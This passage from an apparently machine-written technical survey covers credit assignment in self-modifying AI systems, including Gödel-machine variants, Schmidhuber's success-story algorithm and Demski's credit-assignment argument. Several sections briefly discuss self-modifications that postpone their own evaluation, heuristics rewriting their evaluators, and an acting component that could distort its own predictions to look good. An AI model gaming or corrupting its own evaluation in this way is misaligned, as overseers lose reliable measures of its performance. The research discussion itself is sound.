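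The proposition depends on a good comparison. If the file search caused the first failure and something else caused the second, neither of the two components that the tasks share is at fault. The comparison then lowers the chance of a correct diagnosis from one in five to zero. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming "sound comparative evidence". They also assume that there are few faults and that the model can use the comparison.

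A real agent has to use a language model to guess what two logs have in common, because it has no list of the components each task depends on. The simulations do not test how good those guesses are, because the researchers chose in advance how much more often comparative edits would succeed, from no advantage up to twice as often. When comparative edits had no advantage, the system did about as well as the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

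There is some independent evidence that a model can find a faulty component. In each test in *EvoGen-Harness* (2026), researchers deliberately disturbed one of five parts of an image-generation system's scaffold. A diagnostic component identified the disturbed part 87.9% to 91.4% of the time. But a single disturbed part is the easiest case, and the one the proposition assumes.

#### What it achieved

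The main experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model whose weights stayed fixed. On 60 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of coding exercises in six languages, the agent's score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% from the same starting point, with the same 200 evaluations and 24 modifications. The final agent solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full benchmark, or 93.3%.

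The advantage was smaller on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the score rose from 68.3% to 78.3% with the Mendel Gödel Machine and to 73.3% with its predecessor, a difference of three tasks. (An appendix gives 61.7% for what seems to be the same result.) The scaffold evolved on Polyglot also raised the score on two other benchmarks, from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, so its improvements were not all specific to Polyglot.

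With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialised for coding but weaker at general reasoning, the system improved only from 33.3% to 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified, one task better than its predecessor. Liu and colleagues suggest that this model was worse at working out why the agent had failed, which would fit their assumption that the model must be able to use the comparison.

They also ran the system with each of the new kinds of modification switched off:

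| Available in addition to clonal mutation | Polyglot, 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| Neither (the Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 77.9% |
| Reaction-norm mutation | 74.6% |
| Hybridization | 79.7% |
| Both | 93.2% |

These results have the same structure as the example with two tools. The difference rewards are 13.5 points for reaction-norm mutation and 18.6 for hybridization, which add up to 32.1 even though the total gain is only 15.3. The Shapley values are 5.1 and 10.2, which add up to the gain. Nearly all the gain appears only when both are available, and reaction-norm mutation alone did slightly worse than using neither. However, the researchers say that cost limited the number of repeat runs, so one lucky run could account for much of this pattern.

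The best Polyglot agent went through three modifications. Hybridization added an instruction to read the existing code and tests before writing anything. One reaction-norm mutation then made the agent write a detailed plan and check its solution against that plan, and another made it run the task's tests and revise its solution up to five times. The paper does not score these changes separately. The last change might account for most of the improvement, since the original agent made a single attempt with no feedback from tests.

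An agent that makes five attempts also uses more computation than one that makes only one. To control for this, *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) proposes running the original scaffold with the evolved scaffold's computing budget. Any improvement this produces is due to the extra computation. The method also disables any shortcuts it detects in the evolved scaffold and counts the resulting drop in performance as overfitting.

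### Interactions between components

In the model behind Proposition 1, each component is either right or wrong regardless of the others, so the model cannot represent a tool that is useless until another tool is added.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Ming Liu, 2026) is the most thorough test of how much this matters for agent scaffolds. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a block of text in the prompt of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, adding up the components' separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation between combinations.

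This result supports additive models less than it appears to, because much of the variation comes from one component, the tools block. On a scale from 0 to 1, combinations with tools scored 0.204 on average, and those without scored 0.043. The tools block also contained the instruction for submitting an answer, so the tools' Shapley value of 0.177 includes credit for being able to answer at all.

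Ming Liu also found components whose effect changed sign. Adding structured reasoning to tools alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, while adding it to planning, tools and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. These figures come from a single run. Over ten runs, the system with all four components averaged only 0.170, so much of the reversal may be noise.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a component's effect depended more on which other components were present. Tools alone solved 22%, tools with reflection 33%, and tools with reflection and structured reasoning 43%. Adding planning and memory as well lowered the score to 24%. These figures do not support Liu's conclusion that adding components one at a time would stop at tools alone and miss the best combination, because adding reflection improves on tools alone, and then adding structured reasoning produces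 the best combination. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model that Liu tested only on HotpotQA, the choice of components made almost no difference.

### Removing a component from a program that has adapted to it

In an evolving lineage, later components are written for a program that already contains the earlier ones. Suppose an agent gains a test runner in the fifth generation, and by the tenth its prompt says to call the runner after every edit. If we delete the runner, the agent wastes time calling a missing tool and may score lower than its ancestors did before they had one. The difference reward then counts the damage done by the outdated prompt as part of the runner's contribution.

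Deletion can also understate the runner's contribution. If a later component duplicates the runner's work, deleting the runner changes nothing, even if it was responsible for most of the lineage's early progress.

Adding a component to the original program avoids this problem but measures something different. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports both measurements for a scaffold with four parts, tested on household tasks in a text-based simulator. Evolving only the part that handles reflection and control raised the success rate by 11.9 points. Removing that part from the fully evolved scaffold lowered the rate by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

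The joint search over all four parts left the scaffold almost empty, so there was little to remove. The four parts gained a total of 16.4 points when evolved separately, while the jointly evolved scaffold gained 1.5. The joint search gained less because it produced few components, not because the components interfered with each other.

A fairer comparison lets the rest of the program adapt to the component's absence. *HarnessForge* (2026) describes a system that changes both the scaffold and the model, and its developers reran the process without the scaffold changes. On ToolHop, a benchmark of tool use, the resulting performance loss grew from about 3% in the first round to about 6% in the third. This measures what scaffold changes contribute to the whole process, including their effect on later rounds, but each such comparison requires another evolutionary run.

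## Can a system judge its own past modifications?

To measure a component's contribution by comparison, we have to run the program with and without it under the same conditions. A benchmark allows this, but a system that learns while it works in the world often can't return to earlier conditions. Suppose that in March a delivery robot changes how it learns new routes. By June it has met different streets and traffic and made twenty more changes, and nobody can rerun the spring without the March change. The robot has only a single record of the rewards it received and when.

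Schmidhuber's 1994 report *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* treats every event in a system's life as happening only once, so learning becomes "inductive inference from non-repeatable experiences".

### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes the success-story algorithm. The system has a policy that determines how it acts and can also determine how it learns. Before each modification to the policy, the algorithm saves a copy of the parts that will change. It keeps these copies on a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. The stack also holds checkpoints, each recording a time and the total reward up to then.

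From time to time the algorithm evaluates the modifications:

1. It calculates the reward per unit of time since the latest checkpoint, and the same rate since the checkpoint before that (or since the start of the system's life, if there is no earlier one).
2. If the rate since the latest checkpoint is higher, every modification stays. The algorithm adds a new checkpoint and the system carries on.
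3. If it is not higher, the algorithm undoes everything the system changed after the latest checkpoint, deletes that checkpoint and goes back to step 1.

Suppose a system has collected 100 units of reward by time 100. It made modification 1 at time 40, when the total was 20, and modification 2 at time 80, when the total was 80. It made each modification right after a checkpoint.

| Measured from | Reward since then | Time since then | Rate |
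|---|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Modification 1 | 80 | 60 | 1.33 |
| Modification 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |

The rate since modification 2 is lower than the rate since modification 1, so the algorithm undoes modification 2. It then keeps modification 1, because the rate since that modification (1.33) is higher than the rate over the system's whole life (1.0). The system continues from time 100 with the policy it had just before time 80.

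After every evaluation, the surviving checkpoints t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub> and so on satisfy

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t<sub>1</sub>)]/(t − t<sub>1</sub>) < [R(t) − R(t<sub>2</sub>)]/(t − t<sub>2</sub>) < …,

where R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t. Schmidhuber and colleagues call this the success-story criterion. The rate since modification 1 is an average that includes the time since modification 2, so modification 2 passes only if the stretch after it went better than the stretch between the two modifications. In the example, the system earned 1.5 per unit of time between modifications 1 and 2, and only 1.0 afterwards.

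The clock runs continuously and never resets, so time spent on learning and testing counts too. A slow learning method has to improve results enough to make up for the time it takes. The failure of modification 2 also counts against modification 1, whose rate fell from 1.5 to 1.33 because of the twenty poor time units at the end. This is deliberate, because an early modification affects which later ones the system makes. Its record therefore includes everything that happened afterwards, good or bad. For example, an edit that makes an agent save notes would get credit once a later edit put them to use.

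An early edit must survive until its benefit arrives, so the timing of evaluations matters. Schmidhuber and colleagues see no general way to set the timing in advance, because nobody knows how long rewards will be delayed, so they let the policy influence it. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes the system as learning to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable.

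The 1997 paper acknowledges that this also lets a series of self-modifications postpone its own evaluation to some extent. In one version, the algorithm waits for a set number of rewards before evaluating, so a modification that cut off all reward would delay its own removal until the system came across a reward by chance. But the system cannot falsify the record, because its language has no instruction for changing the stack, the clock or the reward total. EURISKO's heuristics, by contrast, could rewrite the list of discoverers.

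### Seven goals in a maze

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the algorithm on a maze with seven goals, each further from the start than the last. The system had to write a short program to reach each goal, using instructions such as "go forward until the left side is open, then turn left" and a jump instruction for repeating steps. It tried more likely programs first and gave them more time to run. When a program worked, the system modified itself by raising the probability of each instruction in it.

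The simulation had 40 rounds. In the first ten the system had to find four goals, and every ten rounds the researchers added another. They ran the system with and without the success-story algorithm. They also tried resetting the probabilities whenever a new goal appeared, to find out whether old lessons helped. The total number of steps, in thousands, was:

| | Reset at each new goal | Keep earlier learning |
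|---|---|---|
| Without undoing | 1,670 | 1,820 |
| With undoing | 1,050 | 873 |

Without the success-story algorithm, the system did slightly worse when it kept what it had learned than when it started afresh, but with the algorithm it did clearly better. Earlier learning was apparently a mixture of useful and harmful modifications, so it helped only when the system could undo some of them. In the runs that kept earlier learning, 996 modifications were still in force at the end without the algorithm, compared with 63 with it.

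After finding the shortest program that reached goal 5, for example, the system strongly favoured the instructions in that program, which made the program for goal 6 hard to find. Time passed without enough new reward, so the algorithm undid some of the changes. Jump instructions became more likely again, and the system found goal 6 sooner. In the first round with six goals, it needed 85,000 steps to find them all, compared with 192,000 without undoing changes.

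The researchers chose the best learning rate for each version separately and didn't report how much results varied between runs, so the exact ratios may not mean much. But the version with undoing solved every task at every learning rate they tried. The version that kept earlier learning but couldn't undo changes worked only at low rates.

In the maze experiment, the rule for raising probabilities was fixed, so the system couldn't change how it learned. In another experiment it could, because one of its seven instructions raised the probability of a chosen instruction at a chosen place in the program, and could also raise its own. The system learned to calculate a series of functions, from *x* + *y* up to (*x* + *y* − *z*)<sup>8</sup>, in about 100 million trials. Random search would have needed about 10<sup>17</sup> trials for the last function. Of the system's roughly 500,000 self-modifications,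 about 200 were still in force at the end. The rate of self-modification rose sharply soon after the start and fell sharply once there was little left to learn. However, it helped that the tasks became harder only gradually, and the comparison with random search doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to undoing modifications.

### What the record cannot separate

The success-story criterion guarantees that the system earned reward faster after each surviving checkpoint. It does not guarantee that the modifications were the reason.

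The algorithm can misjudge a modification if the environment changes. Suppose the tasks in the first example became harder at time 80, and the system would have earned only 0.7 per unit of time without modification 2. With the modification it earned 1.0, but the algorithm still undoes the modification because the system had earned 1.5 when the tasks were easier. If the tasks became easier instead, a useless modification could survive.

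Abram Demski gives an extreme case in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019). He takes any environment and subtracts the current time from the reward at each step. The average deduction is about 20 over the first 40 steps and about 60 over the next 40, so a modification made at step 40 would have to raise the original reward by more than 40 per step to be kept. The success-story algorithm therefore undoes nearly every modification, even though the deduction is the same whatever the system does and a system that could predict it would ignore it.

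Schmidhuber and colleagues conceded that their method makes little sense when reward keeps falling whatever the learner does. But the method can still work in a changing environment. They cite an experiment with three agents, each chasing one of the others and being chased in turn. All three kept improving, which made the task harder for everyone, but each still built up a growing stack of modifications that had reduced its losses.

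A later modification can also protect a useless earlier one from removal. Suppose modification 1 is useless but happened to come before a lucky stretch, and modification 2 then triples the reward. The algorithm starts from the top of the stack and stops at the first modification that passes, so modification 1 is not re-examined and stays in place as long as modification 2 keeps passing.

The algorithm cannot remove modification 1 and keep modification 2, because undoing an old modification means undoing everything since. This is wasteful unless the later changes depend on the earlier one, and the algorithm has no information about whether they do. Modifications between the same two checkpoints are also kept or undone together.

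### The Gödel machine

All these mistakes come from relying on what happened after a modification. Schmidhuber's later design, described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), avoids them by requiring a proof beforehand. The machine begins with two programs. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and the other searches for proofs.

The proofs start from a set of axioms, statements that the machine takes as given. They describe its hardware, its own initial code, the cost of each operation, whatever its designers know about the environment, and its utility function. The usual utility is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

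u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)],

where r is the reward at each step and T is the end of its life. When the proof searcher has a candidate rewrite, it looks for a proof that

u(rewrite now) > u(do not rewrite now).

If it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of its software, including the proof searcher.

"Do not rewrite now" means continuing to search, with the option of making a better rewrite later. Suppose a rewrite would bring 120 units of future reward, and the present code would bring 100 if it never changed. If the searcher would soon find another rewrite worth 150, and making the first would prevent this, then continuing to search is worth nearly 150. Rewriting now is therefore worth less than continuing to search, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove that it is worth more.

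Under Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, every rewrite a Gödel machine makes to itself is globally optimal, in the sense that making the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the machine's proof searcher to produce an alternative. The theorem holds for any utility function that can be written formally, provided the machine's axioms are consistent.

The proof takes only a few lines because the inequality already compares the rewrite with everything the searcher might find later. The inequality also covers the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, so the Gödel machine doesn't need a separate method for judging changes to its own learning. It has to prove in advance that an early modification will lead to good later ones, whereas the success-story algorithm has to wait to find out.

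In the theorem, a rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to the alternatives that this particular searcher would find in the time available. If the searcher is poor, continuing to search would gain little, so even a mediocre rewrite can be optimal.

The machine also needs axioms that are true, not just consistent. Inconsistent axioms would let it prove that any rewrite was useful, but consistent axioms can also lead it to accept a bad one. If one axiom falsely states that customers never change their orders, the machine may prove that a rewrite is useful and then perform badly when a customer changes an order.

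#### Why the proofs are out of reach

Some proofs should be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. The machine only has to prove that the change saves more time than the little it takes to make, without calculating the change's utility.

Most useful changes to a coding agent cannot currently be proved useful in advance. For example, whether a new editing tool helps depends on which software issues the agent will encounter and how its language model will respond to the tool, and nobody has axioms from which to derive either.

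The search would also take too long. The initial searcher tries programs that write proofs and divides its time among them according to their prior probability. If a program *w* would write the proof in *f* steps, the search takes on the order of *f*/P(*w*) steps. A program of 20 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, has a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup>, so the search could take 10<sup>20</sup> times as long as running the right program. Schmidhuber calls this search optimal because the factor does not grow with the difficulty of the proof. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but the slow one must first find the proof that allows this.

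The Gödel machine is also limited in principle. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass up some real improvements. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, arguing that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". That seems too quick, since programmers routinely adopt unproven changes based on tests, as do the coding agents that have improved in practice. Later designs replace the proof with statistical evidence, and Wang and colleagues claim that results from an agent's clade can approximate the Gödel machine's decision.

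### What every method must assume

Demski argues that these difficulties are not particular to Schmidhuber's designs. If we can run each strategy from the same starting point and compare the totals, we can simply keep the best. A system that learns as it goes may take the decisive action at step 12 and see the result at step 32, after twenty other actions. The reward alone does not show which of them to credit. Any method therefore needs an assumption that connects rewards to actions, and Demski goes through several methods to find theirs:

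| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method | A reward is due to actions in the same episode, such as one game of chess |
| Optimal direct policy search, which tries each strategy for longer and longer | The environment keeps returning to the same situations |
| Q-learning | The system can observe the full state of its environment |
| AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent | Some computable model describes the environment |
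| Success-story algorithm | Good policies earn reward reliably enough to survive evaluation |

Demski considers the last of these progress, because it requires neither separate episodes nor an environment that repeats itself. He still finds the resulting agent less rational than AIXI, which learns a model of its environment and uses that to work out what caused what. (He compares the success-story agent to a person who responds to a rough period in life by forgetting everything they have learned since it began.)

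Demski then suggests a reason why learning to act is harder than learning to predict. If a system gives a 60% chance of rain and it rains, the outcome shows that the number should have been higher. But if a robot takes the left corridor and earns 5, the reward doesn't show whether the right corridor would have earned 8. The robot can't determine whether 5 was good, let alone which of its earlier choices to change. He calls this the "gradient gap", where a gradient is the direction in which to adjust. The usual solution is to learn to predict future reward, as temporal-difference methods do, and then judge actions by whether the prediction goes up or down.

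A system that judges its own past modifications faces a regress. It needs a good model to assign credit, but building one takes a lot of intelligent computation, and learning which computations are worth doing is another credit assignment problem. Suppose a coding agent rewrites the module that decides which of its edits deserve credit. If the new module judges the change, its judgement may be biased towards itself. If the old module judges it, a mistake in the old standard can block its own correction. A third module could judge both, but then something would have to judge that module too.

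Demski concludes that we seem stuck with two levels. One part of the system learns to predict and is judged only on accuracy. The other learns to act on those predictions, and must not be able to alter them, or it could distort them to make its own choices look good. He finds this unsatisfactory, partly because practical concerns ought to influence the predictor. A system with limited computing power should use it to predict things that matter, but any way of telling the predictor what matters might also let the acting part corrupt it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to formalising good reasoning, describes the broader problem of an agent whose parts "can be modified and … can work at cross purposes".

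Both of Schmidhuber's systems stop the regress by fixing a standard at the start. The success-story algorithm keeps its test and its records outside the policy. The Gödel machine can rewrite its axioms, but only after proving from the old axioms that it should. If the designers chose the wrong reward or utility function, neither system can correct the mistake.

### Replies to Demski

Demski describes this part of his argument as conjecture, and he weakened it in the discussion below the post. One commenter proposed a version of REINFORCE without episodes, in which each reward gives credit to every earlier action, with less for older ones. If the credit falls by 10% per step, a reward of 10 at step 32 gives 9 to the action at step 31 and about 1.2 to the decisive action at step 12. This allocation is plainly wrong in any one case, but the errors should average out over many repetitions, because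 an action that gets undeserved credit on one occasion will get undeserved blame on another. Demski eventually accepted this as a plausible counterexample to the claim that learning to act needs a separate model, though he suspected that it still relies on situations recurring.

If that suspicion is right, the reply helps little with self-modification. Errors in assigning credit can average out when a robot repeats an action ten thousand times, such as turning left, but not when it makes a change only once, such as replacing its learning method.

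Another commenter suggested giving each contributor something close to its difference reward, which the discussion calls the Shapley value. Demski answered that a system partway through its only run can't rerun anything unless it has a model to simulate the rerun. His objection applies less to coding agents, whose designers can rerun the benchmark.

Other replies accepted the two levels but disputed that they were a problem. One commenter compared beliefs to a pocket calculator, which is useful without sharing its owner's goals. An unsophisticated system couldn't corrupt its own predictions, and a sophisticated one that cared about the real world would want them to be accurate. The danger lies in between, when a system can corrupt its predictions but doesn't yet have the wisdom to leave them alone. Demski largely agreed, and added that it would help if the predicting part always knew what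 the acting part was doing, because it could then allow for attempts to mislead it.

Two commenters also proposed doing without the separation. One has a theory of learning with incomplete models in which the way a system updates its beliefs depends on its goals from the outset. The other pointed to predictive processing, a theory that the brain produces both perception and movement through a single process of reducing prediction errors. Demski doubted that predictive processing solves the problem, since it may have its own protected level in the part that learns.

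Demski makes an exception for biological evolution, where a genome that leaves more descendants becomes more common without any model of what caused its success. Artificial evolution cannot simply copy this, because the designer has to choose the standard for which programs reproduce. It still has an advantage that Demski attributes to natural evolution, which is that each generation contains many variants whose results can be compared, while a single learner sees only the result of what it actually did.

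## Should credit go to a program's own score or to its descendants?

After every round, the Darwin Gödel Machine has to choose which agent in its archive will produce the next one. It favours agents with high benchmark scores and few children. Zhang and colleagues give each agent a weight,

w = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive.

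Suppose one agent solved 50% of its tasks and another solved 20%. If neither has children, their weights are 0.5 and 0.047, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the better agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, slightly below the weaker agent's. Descendants therefore affect an agent's chances only through their number, so ten excellent children lower its weight as much as ten mediocre ones.

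Besides its rise on SWE-bench, the system improved from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one feature changed. The Polyglot scores here are from the smaller set of tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
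| Initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, each working child replaces its parent, so all later agents build on any bad edit. Keeping low-scoring agents also helped in the SWE-bench run. The final agent's lineage includes two children that scored lower than their parents, in rounds 4 and 56, and a rule that always picks the best agent would have skipped both.

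The version in which the initial agent makes every edit tests whether self-modification helps. Its final SWE-bench score was 11 points below the full system's. But only 32.5% of its children could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. Over 80 rounds, that is about 26 working agents to choose from instead of 41, so some of the gap may come from the full system having more candidates. The full system's run also cost about $22,000, more than twice as much as the run in which the initial agent made every edit. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

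The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of its tasks, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot, where o3-mini attempted the tasks, gained almost nothing from the same change of model (36.8% against 35.6%).

### Credit to the whole clade

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding tasks is also better at improving itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always modifies the best agent so far, relies on the same assumption. Wang and colleagues dispute it, arguing that a high-scoring agent can have poor descendants while a lower-scoring one starts a lineage that keeps improving. They call this the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch".

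Suppose two programs, A and B, have two children each, and every program has attempted ten tests:

| | Own passes | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| B | 4 | 6 | 7 | 17 of 30 (57%) |

A is the better parent by its own score, and B is the better parent by the record of its clade.

Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the score we should expect from the best member of its clade when the search ends:

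CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)],

where a′ ranges over the final clade of agent a, and U is the share of tasks that an agent solves. Most of that clade does not exist yet when the system has to choose a parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore estimates the value from the tests so far:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / tests in the clade.

This estimate is an average, although the quantity it estimates is defined as a maximum. The system narrows the gap by testing promising agents more often. If B's second child attempts another 40 tests and passes 28, the clade's record becomes 45 of 70, or 64%, which is closer to that child's 70%.

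Evolutionary computing had an earlier version of this idea. In 2006 James Whitacre and colleagues described a way to credit search operators, the procedures that produce new candidates, such as different kinds of mutation. An operator earned credit when the candidates it produced had descendants in later generations, rather than for their immediate quality. These operators were a fixed set written by programmers, whereas each program in a self-modifying population may carry its own way of making changes.

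#### Choosing a parent

The Huxley-Gödel Machine does not simply pick the agent with the highest estimate, because many estimates rest on few tests. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures)),

which covers the pass rates that are plausible given the clade's record. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. With τ = 1, A would beat B in about 6% of draws, so the system would still try A occasionally.

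The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it grows as the search goes on and makes the distributions narrower. Halfway through, τ is 2, and the same records would give A a chance of about 1.5%.

B's children are candidates too. The child that passed seven tests has no descendants, so its clade contains only itself and its estimate is 70%, higher than B's. The system will therefore often build on B's best child instead of returning to B.

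#### Testing separately from modifying

The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA test each new agent as soon as they create it, so an agent that fails its first nine tasks may still get more while a more promising older agent gets none. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead decides at each step whether to create an agent or test an existing one on one more task. It chooses which agent to test by Thompson sampling on each agent's own results, not its descendants' results.

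It creates a new agent whenever

N<sup>0.6</sup> ≥ number of agents,

where N is the number of tests so far. A tenth agent therefore gets company after about 47 tests. After 800 tests, the archive has about 55 agents with an average of 15 tests each. The same 800 tests would cover only 13 agents if each one attempted 60 tasks.

At the end, the system returns the agent with the highest pessimistic estimate of its score, which is the first percentile of the distribution based on the agent's own test record. The system would choose an agent that passed 50 of 60 tests over one that passed 9 of 10, because luck can affect the pass rate much more with only ten tests.

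### Does the clade predict improvement?

Wang and colleagues ran all three systems and calculated how well each system's measure predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. For SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the measure is the agent's own score. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, it is the clade's pass rate, excluding the agent itself and the whole branch that contains its best descendant, since otherwise the measure would include part of the result it is meant to predict.

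A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction, and 0 would be no relationship. The weighted figures give more influence to predictions based on more tests:

| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

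The clade's record has the highest correlation in every column. An agent's own score only weakly predicts how well its descendants perform, which fits Rong He's finding that better agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs did not make better edits.

It is less certain how much better the clade is, because each row comes from a different population of agents. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine use the same measure, the agent's own score, yet their weighted correlations differ by 0.16 on SWE-bench and by 0.11 in the other direction on Polyglot. So some of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's advantage could come from the particular agents it produced. Its correlation must also be calculated from fewer of its agents, because an agent with only one child has no tests left once its best branch is removed, and the formula then gives no prediction for it.

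A clade's record might predict better than the agent's own for two reasons. It may reflect how good the agent is at making modifications, which is what Wang and colleagues want to measure. It also contains more tests, which give a less noisy estimate even if all the agents are equally good at modifying themselves. Comparing the clade's record with an equal number of tests on that agent alone would help to separate these explanations.

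#### Scores and computing time

The three systems started from the same agent and each had a budget of 800 test attempts. The hours are the processor time set aside for each run:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Hours | Polyglot | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
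| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

(SICA got stuck on SWE-bench after 360 attempts, because its requests had become too long for the language model.)

The Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half as much time as its predecessor on SWE-bench and about a seventh as much on Polyglot, largely because of scheduling. Testing and modifying are separate jobs, so a processor that finishes one can start another immediately instead of waiting for the rest of the round.

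The comparison shows that the whole design works at least as well as its predecessors with less computing time, though its lead in accuracy is only about two tasks on each benchmark. It doesn't show how much of the result is due to clade credit, because the parent rule, the allocation of tests and the choice of the final agent all changed at once.

A longer run gives better evidence that the system can find useful changes. With 8,000 test attempts across all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the system improved a stronger initial agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested both agents on the 207 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, that the search had not used. The initial agent scored 34.8% and the improved agent scored 40.1%. SWE-agent, the leading human-designed agent on that benchmark, scored 39.6% with the same language model, GPT-5-mini, which is about one task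 fewer than the improved agent.

### The link to the Gödel machine

The Gödel machine rewrites itself only if it can prove that rewriting has higher expected utility than continuing to search. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a system could make the same decisions without the proofs if it knew every agent's true clade metaproductivity.

A hypothetical machine holds one program at a time. In each round the program writes a child, and the machine must keep either the parent or the child and permanently discard the other. Every later program will descend from the one it keeps, so the best choice is the one whose future clade will lead to the better final program. Clade metaproductivity measures this. In reinforcement learning terms, it equals the Q-value of the choice, which is the expected final reward after making it. If the parent and child have equal clade metaproductivity,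 the machine keeps the parent.

The theorem requires trials to be repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task cannot depend on when it attempts the task or what happened before. Benchmarks come close to meeting this requirement because researchers can reset the test environment before each trial. A delivery robot's customers and streets change while it learns, so its trials are not repeatable.

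Counting only the final agent's performance suits a development run in which the intermediate agents do no real work. But suppose an agent serves customers while it modifies itself, performs badly for forty generations and then becomes excellent. Clade metaproductivity would give its ancestors full credit for the final agent and ignore the forty bad generations. The success-story algorithm would count those generations, because it keeps measuring time and reward throughout the run.

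The theorem also assumes that every modification uses the same amount of resources and that proofs use none. In practice, modifications take different amounts of time, and searching for proofs is far too slow.

Even where these assumptions hold, the theorem is about the true value of an agent's clade metaproductivity, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the pass rate of descendants that already exist. The proof doesn't limit how far this estimate can be from the true value. The real system can also return to any agent in the archive, which the machine in the proof cannot do. The theorem gives a good reason to want to know an agent's clade metaproductivity, but this still requires knowing how good its best future descendant will be, which is the hard part.

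### What clade credit gets wrong

The two kinds of credit are identical for a new agent, because it has no descendants and only its own score counts. If it hasn't been tested either, its distribution is flat, meaning every pass rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. Under the formula, its sampled pass rate would be higher than both A's and B's in about 43% of draws. New agents therefore have a chance of being selected, but selecting an untested one is close to guessing.

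An agent's first few test results can also be misleading. Easy tasks usually finish sooner than hard ones, so when many processors work in parallel, an agent's early results come mostly from easy tasks. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tasks, after which their success rates fell quickly. The bias had almost disappeared once an agent had attempted more than 50 tasks.

An ancestor also gets credit for its descendants' luck. If a child passes a few tests by chance, further testing will correct the mistake. Luck in the edits is harder to correct. Suppose two agents each have a one in ten chance of making a useful edit, and one of them succeeds on its first attempt. Its child really is better, so more tests only confirm the clade's high pass rate. The ancestor now looks like the better parent, although its next edit is no more likely to succeed. To find this out, the system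 would have to produce many more children from both agents. (The damage is limited, because the successful child has an even higher estimate than its parent and will usually be the one that produces the next agents.)

The average can also understate an ancestor's value. Suppose an agent passes 5 of 10 tests. Nine of its children pass 1 of 10 each, and the tenth passes 9. The clade's record is 23 of 110, or 21%, although its best member passes 90%. Extra tests for the best child will gradually raise the figure, but until then an agent that makes bold edits, most of which fail, scores lower than one whose children are all mediocre.

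Finally, the estimate counts a distant descendant's tests as heavily as a child's. After ten generations, other agents have made nine of the ten edits between the ancestor and that descendant. The ancestor may have made those nine edits possible by improving how its lineage edits code, or it may have contributed very little.

### When the improvement procedure can change too

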